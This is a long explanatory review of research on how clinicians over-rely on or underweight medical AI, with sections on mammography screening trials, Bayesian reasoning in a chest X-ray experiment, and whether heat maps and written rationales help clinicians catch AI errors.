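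Regularly testing the software on a separate set of local images, as an editorial quoted by Hall proposes, would overcome the shortage of cases. If the software detected 90% of 200 past cancers, its true sensitivity would be between about 85% and 94%. Such testing works best when a biopsy or later follow-up can settle the diagnosis, and less well for conditions such as knee arthritis. In Baltay and colleagues' study, an expert panel found arthritis in 5 of the 25 knees that a public database listed as free of it.

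Clinicians can sometimes sense that a tool is poor without learning the correct diagnoses. In Rainey, Bond and colleagues' *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), radiographers and students read X-rays of arms and hands with help from an AI that was right on only 12 of 21 examinations. Nobody told them the correct answers, but their reported trust in the AI fell during the study. The AI's feedback generally improved their accuracy, but not when it was wrong.

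### Physicians who saw the outcomes

Immediate feedback may not be enough either. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran two online experiments with 223 physicians, who each decided whether to treat 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. After each decision, the physician immediately saw whether the patient had recovered.

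In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whether or not they were labeled "highly sensitive". The 105 physicians treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. They then rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100. The correct answer for both groups was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates. On average, the physicians answered 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" group and 51 for the other.

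The drug in the second experiment was useless, because 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The correct rating was therefore 0, but the 118 physicians gave average ratings of 67.6 and 47.2.

Following the labels may have made them harder to disprove. A physician who treats 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients leaves only 3 untreated, too few to show how many would recover anyway. In the first experiment, she would also see about 19 of the 27 treated patients recover. If she treated 17 patients in the other group, about 12 would recover. The recovery rates are the same, but a physician who remembers the number of recoveries would think the labels were right.

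Physicians who rated the AI as more reliable did not give the drug significantly more often, which is another reason not to use stated trust to measure how much physicians rely on AI.

The physicians knew nothing about the disease and had no particular reason to doubt the labels, so deferring to what looked like an established system could be sensible, even after 60 patients. Vinas and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out. This defense is weaker for the second experiment, because the researchers told participants that nobody had yet proved the drug effective. The researchers also relied on participants' own reports that they were doctors, and treating imaginary patients is quite different from reading a mammogram.

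### Screening programs in Sweden and Germany

Large studies of current AI in screening programs have had better results than these experiments might suggest. They have also had better results than studies of an earlier generation of computer-aided detection, which American clinics widely adopted for mammograms. Pesapane recalls that studies of hundreds of thousands of women later failed to find the expected benefit from that earlier software.

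The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, the software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them detect suspicious areas. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Their main outcome was interval cancers, which are found between a clear screening and the next one, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The detection rates in the table come from an earlier analysis of the trial, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes.

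| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI support also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance. The trial was designed to test whether AI support would increase interval cancers by no more than 20%, and it narrowly met that goal, as the data are compatible with a change between a 35% decrease and an 18% increase. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm).

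Germany's PRAIM study, by Eisemann and colleagues, was larger but not randomized. It covered 461,818 women at 12 sites, and radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI. After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and slightly fewer women had to return for further tests with AI. The adjustment matters a great deal because some radiologists used the AI's own software to read the mammograms it had tagged as normal and another program to read the rest.

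More than half of the extra cancers in PRAIM were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never become invasive, so some may have been overdiagnosed. When the study appeared in January 2025, follow-up data on interval cancers were not yet available.

### How screening can improve while readers still defer

AI can improve screening overall and still cause radiologists to miss some cancers. Suppose 100 women have cancer and the AI marks 85 of the tumors. The table uses Taib and colleagues' sensitivities of 71% and 39% for the cancers the AI misses. The sensitivities for the cancers it marks, 75% without AI and 92% with it, are invented.

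| | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 85 cancers that the AI marks | 64 | 78 |
| 15 cancers that the AI misses | 11 | 6 |
| All 100 cancers | 75 | 84 |

Sensitivity rises from 75% to 84%, although the radiologist now misses five cancers that the AI did not mark and that she would have found alone. The net effect depends on how good the AI is. If it marked only 60 of the 100 cancers, and sensitivity for marked and unmarked cancers stayed the same, she would find 73 cancers without AI and 71 with it. An experiment on wrong suggestions measures only the losses, while a screening trial measures the total but can't identify the women whose cancers were missed because of the AI.

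Such losses may have occurred in PRAIM. In the AI group, the software tagged 154,891 examinations as normal. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on a tagged examination, compared with 30 seconds on one the software had left unclassified. They found 20 cancers among the tagged examinations. In the comparison group, they found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations the AI had also classified as normal. At that rate, they would have found about 36 among the AI group's tagged examinations.

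Deference could explain the shortfall of 16, but so could the radiologists' choice of software, and the numbers are small. Eisemann and colleagues write that the normal tags "may exploit automation bias", and see a benefit in this because radiologists may call back fewer healthy women.

Even if the loss of 16 cancers were real, it would be small compared with the gains from PRAIM's alerts. The software showed an alert only after a radiologist had judged a suspicious mammogram to be normal, so the AI's marks could not influence that first judgment. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say that these cancers would otherwise have gone undetected, though the second radiologist might have caught some. Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and only follow-up can show how many of those women had cancer.

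Readers in Taib and colleagues' study handled false prompts better than missing ones, which somewhat supports setting the AI's threshold low. But a low threshold produces more prompts, and these take time to check. According to AuntMinnie, the median reading time was 25 seconds for cases with no prompts and 34 seconds for cases with four or more.

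## Radiologists who gave accurate AI predictions too little weight

Mammogram readers who accept wrong AI suggestions rely on AI too much, but in a larger experiment with chest X-rays, radiologists gave too little weight to an AI that was more accurate than most of them. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that seeing the AI's predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. The first version of the study, from 2023, reached the same conclusion.

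### The chest X-ray experiment

The researchers recruited 227 radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. The X-rays came from 324 past patients at Stanford. For each possible finding, participants used a slider to give its probability and said whether it called for treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lungs) and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest.

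Each radiologist worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions added, with the patient's history added, and with both. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 X-rays and based its predictions only on the image. Before starting, the radiologists saw 50 example cases with the AI's output and a summary of how the AI had compared with radiologists in earlier research.

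Most of these findings have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with five experienced chest specialists who judged every case. They counted a finding as present if the specialists' average probability estimate was above 50%.

The AI had a c-statistic of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of the AI's predictions and a radiologist's own would have reached 0.88. When the radiologists could see the AI's predictions, their estimates were 18% closer to them, but their average error did not fall significantly. Seeing the patient's history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

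Average accuracy barely changed because two opposite effects offset each other. Seeing the AI's prediction made radiologists more accurate when the AI put the probability of a finding below 20%, but less accurate when it put the probability between roughly 20% and 60%. Someone who used the predictions correctly would not do worse with them on average, because she could disregard any that were unhelpful. The radiologists must therefore have been combining the predictions wrongly with what they already knew.

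### How far a radiologist should move

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to combine two pieces of evidence. Suppose a radiologist looks at an X-ray and puts the chance of disease at 20%, which means odds of 1 to 4. The AI then flags the image, as it does for 90% of patients with the disease and 10% of patients without it. Its flag is nine times likelier with the disease than without, a figure called the likelihood ratio. To update, she multiplies her odds by it:

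new odds = 1/4 × 9 = 2.25

Odds of 2.25 to 1 equal a probability of 2.25 / 3.25, or about 69%. Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 100 patients to whom she gives a 20% chance of disease, 20 have the disease, and the AI flags 18 of them. It also flags 8 of the 80 patients without the disease, so 18 of the 26 flagged patients have it.

This calculation assumes that the two judgments are independent, meaning that among patients with the disease, and among those without it, the AI is equally likely to flag the image whatever the radiologist thinks. That is unlikely when both have read the same X-ray. A harmless shadow that made her suspicious may also trigger the AI. Among healthy patients to whom she gives a 20% chance of disease, the AI might flag 30% instead of 10%. The likelihood ratio for patients she places at 20% is then 3, and the correct probability after a flag is 43%. If she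 uses 9, she counts the shadow twice and her estimate is 26 percentage points too high.

A radiologist who ignores the overlap between her information and the AI's can even adjust her estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of all patients have a condition, she puts one patient's probability at 60%, and a well-calibrated AI puts it at 30%. Because 30% is above the 10% average, treating the AI's prediction as independent evidence would raise her estimate to 85%. But if the AI usually gives at least 50% to X-rays that look this suspicious to her, 30% is low for such an X-ray and should reduce her estimate.

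### Two errors in combining the evidence

To find out what the radiologists were doing, Agarwal and colleagues fitted an equation to the cases that the same person had read both with and without AI:

log-odds of final estimate = b × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + d × log-odds of own estimate

A radiologist who combines the evidence correctly has b and d both equal to 1 and uses a likelihood ratio that allows for the overlap. If b is smaller than d, she underweights the AI relative to her own judgment, which the researchers call automation neglect. If she uses the likelihood ratio for patients in general, she treats the AI's evidence as independent of her own, which they call signal dependence neglect.

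The best-fitting version included both errors, with b at 0.26 and d at 0.88. The table applies these weights to the radiologist who started at 20%.

| How she uses the AI's flag | Final estimate |
|---|---|
| Correctly, if the judgments are independent | 69% |
| Correctly, if they overlap as described above | 43% |
| With the average weights from the experiment | 34% |

Giving accurate predictions too little weight can't explain why the AI sometimes made radiologists worse, because a radiologist who moves in the right direction but not far enough still gets closer to the right answer. If she ignores the overlap between the AI's information and her own, however, she can move too far or in the wrong direction.

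To check this, the researchers sorted the cases by how ignoring the overlap would change someone's estimate. In 22.5% of cases, the estimate would move in the wrong direction, and the radiologists' average error in these cases rose by 4.2 percentage points with AI. In 25.1%, it would move in the right direction and no further than the evidence justified, and the error fell by 9.5 points. In the other 52.4%, it would move in the right direction but might go too far, and the error rose by 3.2 points. Weighted by the number of cases, these changes almost cancel out.

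The conclusion that radiologists made two errors is still inferred from a statistical model, in a part of the analysis that the researchers had not registered in advance. The inference requires an estimate of how much the AI's prediction added to what each radiologist had seen in the image, which nobody can observe directly. The researchers also leave open the possibility that the radiologists reasoned correctly from a mistaken idea of how good the AI was. The radiologists did lower their estimates when the AI's prediction was close to zero, which doesn't fit the rival explanation that fear of blame makes them willing to raise their estimates but not to lower them.

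*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found that people gave AI recommendations too little weight, in an experiment on how they update their beliefs. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found the same in a fact-checking task and attributed it more to people's overconfidence in their own judgment than to distrust of the AI. This may also be true of the radiologists, since only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate when surveyed afterwards.

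### Giving each case to the AI or to a radiologist

If radiologists are bad at combining AI predictions with their own judgment, a hospital could let either the AI or a radiologist decide each case alone. Agarwal and colleagues calculated whether the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist with AI should decide cases at each level of the AI's prediction. They added the cost of errors to the cost of the radiologist's time, which they put at $10 a case. Based on the participants' choices, they treated a false alarm as half as costly as a missed diagnosis.

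For airspace opacity, the AI would decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis cost less than $100. If it cost so much that radiologists' time hardly mattered, radiologists would handle 51% of cases, most of them without seeing the AI's prediction. Compared with giving every case to an unassisted radiologist, this split would reduce errors and save $4.90 a case. Giving a case to a radiologist with AI was rarely the best option, because the AI alone was more accurate where its predictions helped radiologists most, and radiologists did better without it where its predictions were uncertain. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would go to a radiologist with AI.

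The calculation treats one finding at a time, which probably exaggerates the savings. If someone has to open the X-ray anyway to look for a broken rib, letting the AI decide about airspace opacity saves little time. The calculation also assumes that radiologists would read a case the same way if they knew the AI had passed it on, though they might conclude that the case was difficult.

A more basic objection is that high confidence alone doesn't make the AI the right choice. Suppose a well-calibrated AI gives 100 patients a 95% risk. About five of them won't have the disease, and a radiologist who has read their histories may be able to tell which. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves more generally that any fixed rule for turning two parties' calibrated probabilities into decisions will in some settings do worse than the less accurate party, unless it essentially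 always defers to the same one. The theorem doesn't rule out the split for chest X-rays, because Agarwal and colleagues had data on how well each option performed. But a hospital would need such data from its own patients and radiologists before adopting a similar rule. The rule would be more dangerous with an AI whose confidence is badly calibrated, like the COVID-19 detectors.

The argument for hiding the AI's predictions is weaker than the argument for letting it decide some cases alone. In the fact-checking experiment, the best policy also let the AI decide when it was confident, but showed people its prediction in the remaining cases. Showing the prediction helped almost not at all, but did no harm.

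Whether AI advice helps may depend on how much the AI's information overlaps with the clinician's. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of people who ignore this overlap. When there is little overlap, AI advice improves their decisions. With moderate overlap, advice from a weak AI makes their decisions worse, but advice from a strong one improves them. With a lot of overlap, showing them the advice is never the best option, and a hospital should switch directly from human decisions to AI decisions once the AI is good enough. In all three cases, using the AI alone eventually becomes the best option if the AI keeps improving and people never learn to use it better. The model assumes they never learn, but training might change that.

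### Which radiologists benefit

In the chest X-ray experiment, 48% of radiologists became more accurate with AI. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analyzed 140 of the participants and 15 findings. On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI's effect ranged from reducing a radiologist's average error by 1.4 points to increasing it by 1.3. These differences are substantial, because average errors without AI ranged only from about 6 to 14 points.

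Years of experience, specialization in chest imaging and previous use of AI did not predict which radiologists would benefit from it. Yu and colleagues used all three to identify the radiologists likely to gain more, but that group improved by 0.07 points and the rest improved by 0.09. The AI's errors mattered more, since inaccurate predictions made radiologists less accurate. Among the pathologists who estimated tumor cells, those with more experience relied less on AI, which helps only when the AI is wrong.

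Yu and colleagues show that chance can easily make weaker radiologists appear to gain the most from AI. A radiologist who happens to do badly on a set of X-rays will look weak, and will probably do better on the same X-rays the next time, with or without AI. The researchers found a strong link between skill and improvement when they measured both on the same patients, but the link was no longer statistically significant when they used different patients for each.

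Martin (2026) found a clearer pattern among all 227 radiologists in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* by also considering their calibration, or how well their confidence matched their accuracy. Among radiologists who were equally accurate without AI, those with better calibration tended to gain more from it. Among those with similar calibration, the less accurate gained more. Radiologists whose calibration was one standard deviation better had an extra gain of about 0.5 percentage points, as large as the average gain from AI (from 90.1% to 90.6% across 15 findings). The result is tentative because the association with calibration was not significant under another common measure of it.

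Radiologists also vary widely in how often they accept the AI's findings in ordinary practice. In the hospital system that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied, some rejected half of the lung clots the AI flagged, while others accepted nearly all.

### Certified software that saved time

AI can also fail to improve accuracy when clinicians follow it closely. Johannes Knitza and colleagues tested Prof. Valmed, a chatbot-like system certified for medical use in Europe, in the randomized ALLIANCE trial. According to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), 82 physicians in Germany and Norway each diagnosed three written cases of rare rheumatic diseases. Only about a quarter of the physicians were rheumatologists. The comparison group could use any resource except large language models, according to the trial's registry entry on Syfrah.

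| | With Prof. Valmed | With other resources |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before using any help | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| Correct afterwards | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

The figures for doctors' accuracy before they used any help come from Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026). Both groups improved by about the same amount, and the software cut the time by more than half. But with only about 120 answers in each group, the trial could have missed a difference in accuracy of several points.

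Radiologists could have gained a lot from the chest X-ray AI but didn't, whereas physicians had little to gain from the Prof. Valmed software on these cases. Alone, the software was right 33.3% of the time, no better than physicians with their usual resources. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers found substantial over-reliance and little under-reliance. Physicians' average confidence rose from 39% to 57% after they used the software, far above their accuracy. Confidence also exceeded accuracy in the comparison group, so the software can't be the only cause of the overconfidence.

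Saving time and improving accuracy may conflict. In an earlier trial by several of the same researchers, students with a language model were more accurate than both students without one and the model alone (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2025, *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology*). They took 505 seconds per case, compared with 287 for students without the model. The participants and software differed from those in the later trial, so the extra time may not be what made them more accurate.

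### When clinicians discount AI and when they defer to it

These settings differ most clearly in how strong an opinion the clinician has before seeing the AI's output. The radiologists were reading a familiar kind of image and could form their own view. Most of the ALLIANCE physicians were working outside their specialty on diseases they might never have seen, so they had less reason to resist a plausible answer. The physicians who trusted meaningless labels for an invented disease had even less basis for an opinion of their own.

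The form of the output probably matters too. A radiologist can respond to a probability by moving her estimate a few points, but she may simply accept or reject a named diagnosis or a mammogram category. The experiments differ in both respects, and in the quality of the AI, so they can't show which difference matters most.

A radiologist can give the AI too little weight and still be misled when it is wrong. Suppose she puts a patient's probability of disease at 40%, and the AI wrongly gives a result that is normally 100 times more likely in patients with the disease than in patients without it. With the average weights from the chest X-ray experiment, she would give the AI about a quarter of the weight it should get if its judgment and hers were independent. Her estimate would still rise to 70%.

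## Whether explanations help clinicians catch AI errors

A radiologist who sees only an AI's prediction can't tell whether the software responded to a cloudy patch in the lung or to a marker at the edge of the image. Developers therefore often add an explanation, such as a heat map, a set of similar cases or a written rationale. They hope it will help her notice when the AI is wrong. For that to work, three things must be true:

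- The explanation shows the model's actual reasons.
- Clinicians can tell whether those reasons are good.
- Clinicians who see bad reasons reject the output.

### How a heat map is made

Grad-CAM, a common method of making heat maps, starts from a network's prediction for one image and works backward:

1. By its last layers, the network has reduced the image to a coarse grid, often 7 squares by 7, and recorded how strongly each of several hundred learned patterns appears in each square.
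2. The software takes a diagnosis, normally the one the network favored, and calculates how much its score would rise if each pattern were slightly stronger. This is the pattern's weight.
3. In each square, the software multiplies every pattern's strength by its weight and adds up the results. It treats negative totals as zero.
4. It stretches the grid over the original image and colors the squares with the highest totals red.

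Suppose one square contains a cloudy texture with a strength of 3 and a weight of 0.5, and a sharp edge with a strength of 2 and a weight of −0.2. Its total is 3 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.2 = 1.1. The map shows the radiologist only a color for 1.1, without identifying the texture or the edge. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues point out in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* that such maps show where a model focused but not what it focused on.

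A heat map can look sensible even when the diagnosis is wrong. Pneumonia and heart failure can both cloud the lower lungs, so a network that confuses them may highlight the same area as one that gets the diagnosis right. The radiologist sees red over a cloudy area, thinks of a medical reason for it, and assumes the network highlighted the area for that reason. Developers also usually scale the colors separately for each image, so some area will be red even if the network gave its diagnosis a probability of only 51%.

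Heat maps also have technical faults. *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, a 2026 review, warns that some types change substantially after tiny changes to the image, and that Grad-CAM may highlight broad regions instead of precise structures. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* reports that heat maps were consistently worse than radiologists at locating disease on X-rays.

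### Similar cases and written rationales

Other explanations can be further from the model's reasons. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested two of them on photographs of skin. One showed similar images whose diagnosis matched the AI's prediction. If the AI mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, the user would see only melanomas, even if some harmless moles looked just as similar.

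The other was a rationale written by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images, after a separate network had made the diagnosis. The text could describe the photograph accurately without revealing anything about how that network had reached its answer. HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’* quotes the legal scholar Boris Babic and colleagues, who say after-the-fact explanations give people "ersatz understanding".

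A user usually has no way to check such an explanation. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes three networks that graded dementia from brain scans, each with an accuracy above 82%. The researchers explained them with LIME, which builds a simple model that imitates a complex one for cases close to the patient's. The explanations overlapped, but each included brain areas that the others did not. The networks may have used different areas, or the simple models may have been poor imitations.

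### A heat map that exposed the bias

Even when a heat map reveals a bad reason, clinicians may not act on it. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) at the University of Michigan tested this with models they had deliberately biased. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants took part. These clinicians used written cases and chest X-rays to judge whether patients' acute respiratory failure was caused by pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which narrows the airways. All of them saw an AI's ratings for some patients, and about half also saw its heat maps.

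One of the biased models gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or older. Its heat maps highlighted low bone density, a sign of age rather than pneumonia. The clinicians averaged 73% accuracy without AI. The table shows their accuracy with AI, as reported in AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
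| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased predictions lowered the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Adding heat maps reduced that loss by 2.2 points, a difference that could have been due to chance. When the model was accurate, heat maps added 1.5 points, so they made about as much difference whether the model's reasons were good or bad.

The clinicians may not have known what to look for. Two thirds were unaware that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, and training might have helped them. The experiment can't show whether they overlooked the highlighted bones or noticed them and accepted the prediction anyway.

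Explanations have a better record of helping the people who check a model than of helping clinicians. DeGrave and colleagues used heat maps to find shortcuts in COVID-19 detectors, though they had to edit the X-rays to confirm them. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model of deaths in intensive care in which a priest's visit strongly predicted that a patient would die soon. A developer can look through thousands of explanations and notice that many point to bones or a priest's visit, but a clinician sees only one at a time, and it may look fine. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* warns that the same features can be the main contributors to both correct and incorrect predictions.

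### Why written reasons misled lay people most

In a August 2026 Nature Medicine study, Xu and colleagues compared four ways of presenting an AI's diagnosis. Each of the 623 lay participants judged whether the spots in 12 photographs were melanomas or harmless moles. The AI classified 10 of the 12 correctly. On average, it raised participants' accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%, but the effect depended on whether the AI was right. The table gives the changes in accuracy in percentage points.

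| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and stated confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With a written rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Explanations did not help people catch errors. The losses in the third column were larger with every type of explanation than with the prediction alone, although only the written rationale was clearly worse. Explanations made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong.

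Xu and colleagues suggest that written rationales persuade people because they are easy to follow. People have to interpret a heat map or compare similar images, while a rationale connects what is visible to a conclusion in fluent prose. A rationale can also change what people see. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and its rationale was that one half did not match the other. Few moles are perfectly symmetrical, so a person who looks for a mismatch will probably find one. The AI rarely invented features in its rationales, but it often cited ambiguous ones.

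Lay people didn't seem to be judging the quality of the reasons either. They trusted correct predictions more when these came with written rationales, most noticeably when dermatologists had rated the rationales as poor. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing. The researchers say the instructions given to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone, which may explain some of this.

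A persuasive explanation can still raise average accuracy. Compared with the prediction alone, the written rationale raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. If people kept responding in the same way, the rationale would improve overall accuracy unless the AI was wrong about more than 42% of images. But a missed melanoma and a needless worry about a harmless mole have equal weight in average accuracy, and most of the participants' improvement with AI came from harmless moles.

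### Were the physicians resilient?

The experiment also included 153 primary care physicians, who had a harder task. They entered up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, without seeing the patient's history. The published paper's abstract calls them "resilient" because wrong predictions barely changed their accuracy.

The physicians had little accuracy to lose, however. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. If a physician who would have been wrong anyway replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's, her accuracy doesn't change, although she has relied on the AI too much. Physicians also left many correct predictions out of first place. With AI, their first diagnosis was right about 33% of the time, when the AI was right about 79% of the time. (They were more willing to list its answer second or third, and the right diagnosis was among their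 three about 60% of the time.)

Among 320 medical students who did the same task, a larger share were "deferential" than among the physicians, which is better evidence for the value of expertise. The researchers defined "deferential" as getting every answer wrong when the AI was wrong. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu explains that experts can check a rationale against what they know, while for less experienced users it "may become part of the evidence". But the measure of deference is also flawed, because it can count physicians as deferential when they missed the photographs only because they were difficult. A physician who ignored the AI completely and was right 11.5% of the time would miss both of two photographs the AI got wrong in 78% of cases, and all of three in 69%.

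Written rationales did not clearly make the physicians more or less accurate than other formats. According to Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 with a rationale, but the difference could have been due to chance. Rationales did make the physicians' confidence a better guide to their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49 between the two, compared with 0.08 without AI. That could help if it leads unsure physicians to refer patients to a dermatologist.

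### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's suggestion. Some made a diagnosis first and then saw the suggestion. Others saw the suggestion with the photograph and later reconsidered their answer with the suggestion hidden. Final accuracy was about the same in both groups.

The order may still have affected how people reached their answers. Among physicians who received written rationales, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's suggestion first. Among lay people it was 8.4 points higher on average, which could have been due to chance. According to the preprint's abstract, showing the AI's suggestion first led to worse outcomes when that suggestion was wrong. The published abstract claims only that this order "may lead to stronger anchoring bias", the tendency to stay close to the first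 answer one sees.

Asking clinicians to decide first also has a drawback, because a doctor who has committed to a diagnosis may defend it. The chest X-ray radiologists gave accurate AI predictions too little weight even when they had no earlier answer to defend. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy if they came before physicians had formed a hypothesis, but hardly helped afterwards. In the German screening study, however, alerts that appeared only after a radiologist had disagreed with the AI led to many cancer diagnoses. Such alerts leave the first judgment independent and take little time.

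### Sonographers who couldn't use the reasons

Nicolson and colleagues avoided one weakness of after-the-fact explanations by using a network that makes predictions by comparing parts of a new ultrasound image with parts of training images. The comparisons it displays are therefore a large part of the actual calculation. In 2025, nine sonographers and an obstetrics trainee used it to estimate fetal age from images of the head. They judged 65 images without help, then with the network's estimates, and finally with its explanations as well.

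The ten participants' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimates, and to 14.3 when explanations were added. The second improvement could have been due to chance, or to practice, since the explanations always came last. Four of the ten did worse with explanations than with the estimates alone. Neither experience nor earlier opinions of AI predicted who would benefit, but participants who found the explanations helpful tended to improve.

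The sonographers' comments suggest why clinicians may not be able to use an explanation even when it is accurate. One wrote that the highlighted boxes sometimes marked the back of the skull and sometimes the front, in images taken from different positions, and added that "you cannot analyse that area with the naked eye but maybe the algorithm can". If the network uses details that people can't see, a clinician can't tell whether its reasons are good. Sonographers also normally estimate age by measuring the head, so none of them had been trained to do it by eye. Explanations that refer to measurements might have worked better.

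### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

Spitzer and colleagues' 2026 experiment produced the best result for written explanations. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases with scans. One group worked without AI, while the others received advice from the language model GPT-4 as a short answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a step-by-step rationale for one diagnosis. Radiologists with the step-by-step rationale were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those with the short answer.

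Part of that advantage may have come from better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also made it more accurate, with 80% of its diagnoses correct compared with 75% for the short answers. That is one extra case out of 20, which could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points. Step-by-step rationales kept their advantage when the researchers adjusted for GPT-4's accuracy. The advantage was no longer statistically significant when they looked only at cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, though this also left out cases where the advice could have made the most difference.

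Spitzer and colleagues' figures on wrong advice don't support their conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists spot errors. When both the diagnosis and the reasons were wrong, radiologists followed 30.4% of the step-by-step advice and 30.6% of the short answers. With the list of five diagnoses, they followed the top one 80% of the time, perhaps because a long list looks complete and discourages people from considering others. They also accepted correct diagnoses about as often when the step-by-step reasoning was faulty (94%) as when it was sound (91%).

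Other studies of specialists have found small average effects. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, by Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, reports that explanations raised dermatologists' accuracy by 2.8 points over AI without them. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy reading brain scans was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI and 88.5% with AI and heat maps. The difference between AI with and without heat maps was not significant. An average gain also can't show whether clinicians rejected more wrong predictions or just accepted more right ones.

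### Should reliance depend on reasons or on results?

Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether clinicians need to understand an AI. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that demonstrated accuracy matters more. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they were justified because they had evidence that it worked. Unlike aspirin, an AI can perform differently from one hospital to another, which is a reason to test it where it will be used. The Epic sepsis model, for example, ranked patients much better at some sites than at others, and an explanation of one patient's score would not have revealed this difference.

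Marzyeh Ghassemi, who is also one of Xu's co-authors, reached a similar conclusion with Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam in 2021. They argued that current explanations can't justify individual decisions, and that rigorous testing, including tests on outside patients, is a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations. Critics can answer that a test gives an average, while a doctor must decide about one patient, who may differ from those tested. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) defend explanations against such criticism and see them as a protection against losing control of AI that testing alone can't provide. The concern about individual patients is sound, but the heat maps in Jabbour's experiment gave clinicians this kind of information and did little to protect them from the AI's errors.

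Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, rejects after-the-fact explanations for a different reason. An explanation that matched a complex network in every case would have to be as complex as the network, so a simpler one must sometimes be wrong about it. She wants developers to build models that people can understand instead, such as a short list of rules or a points score, where the calculation is also the explanation.

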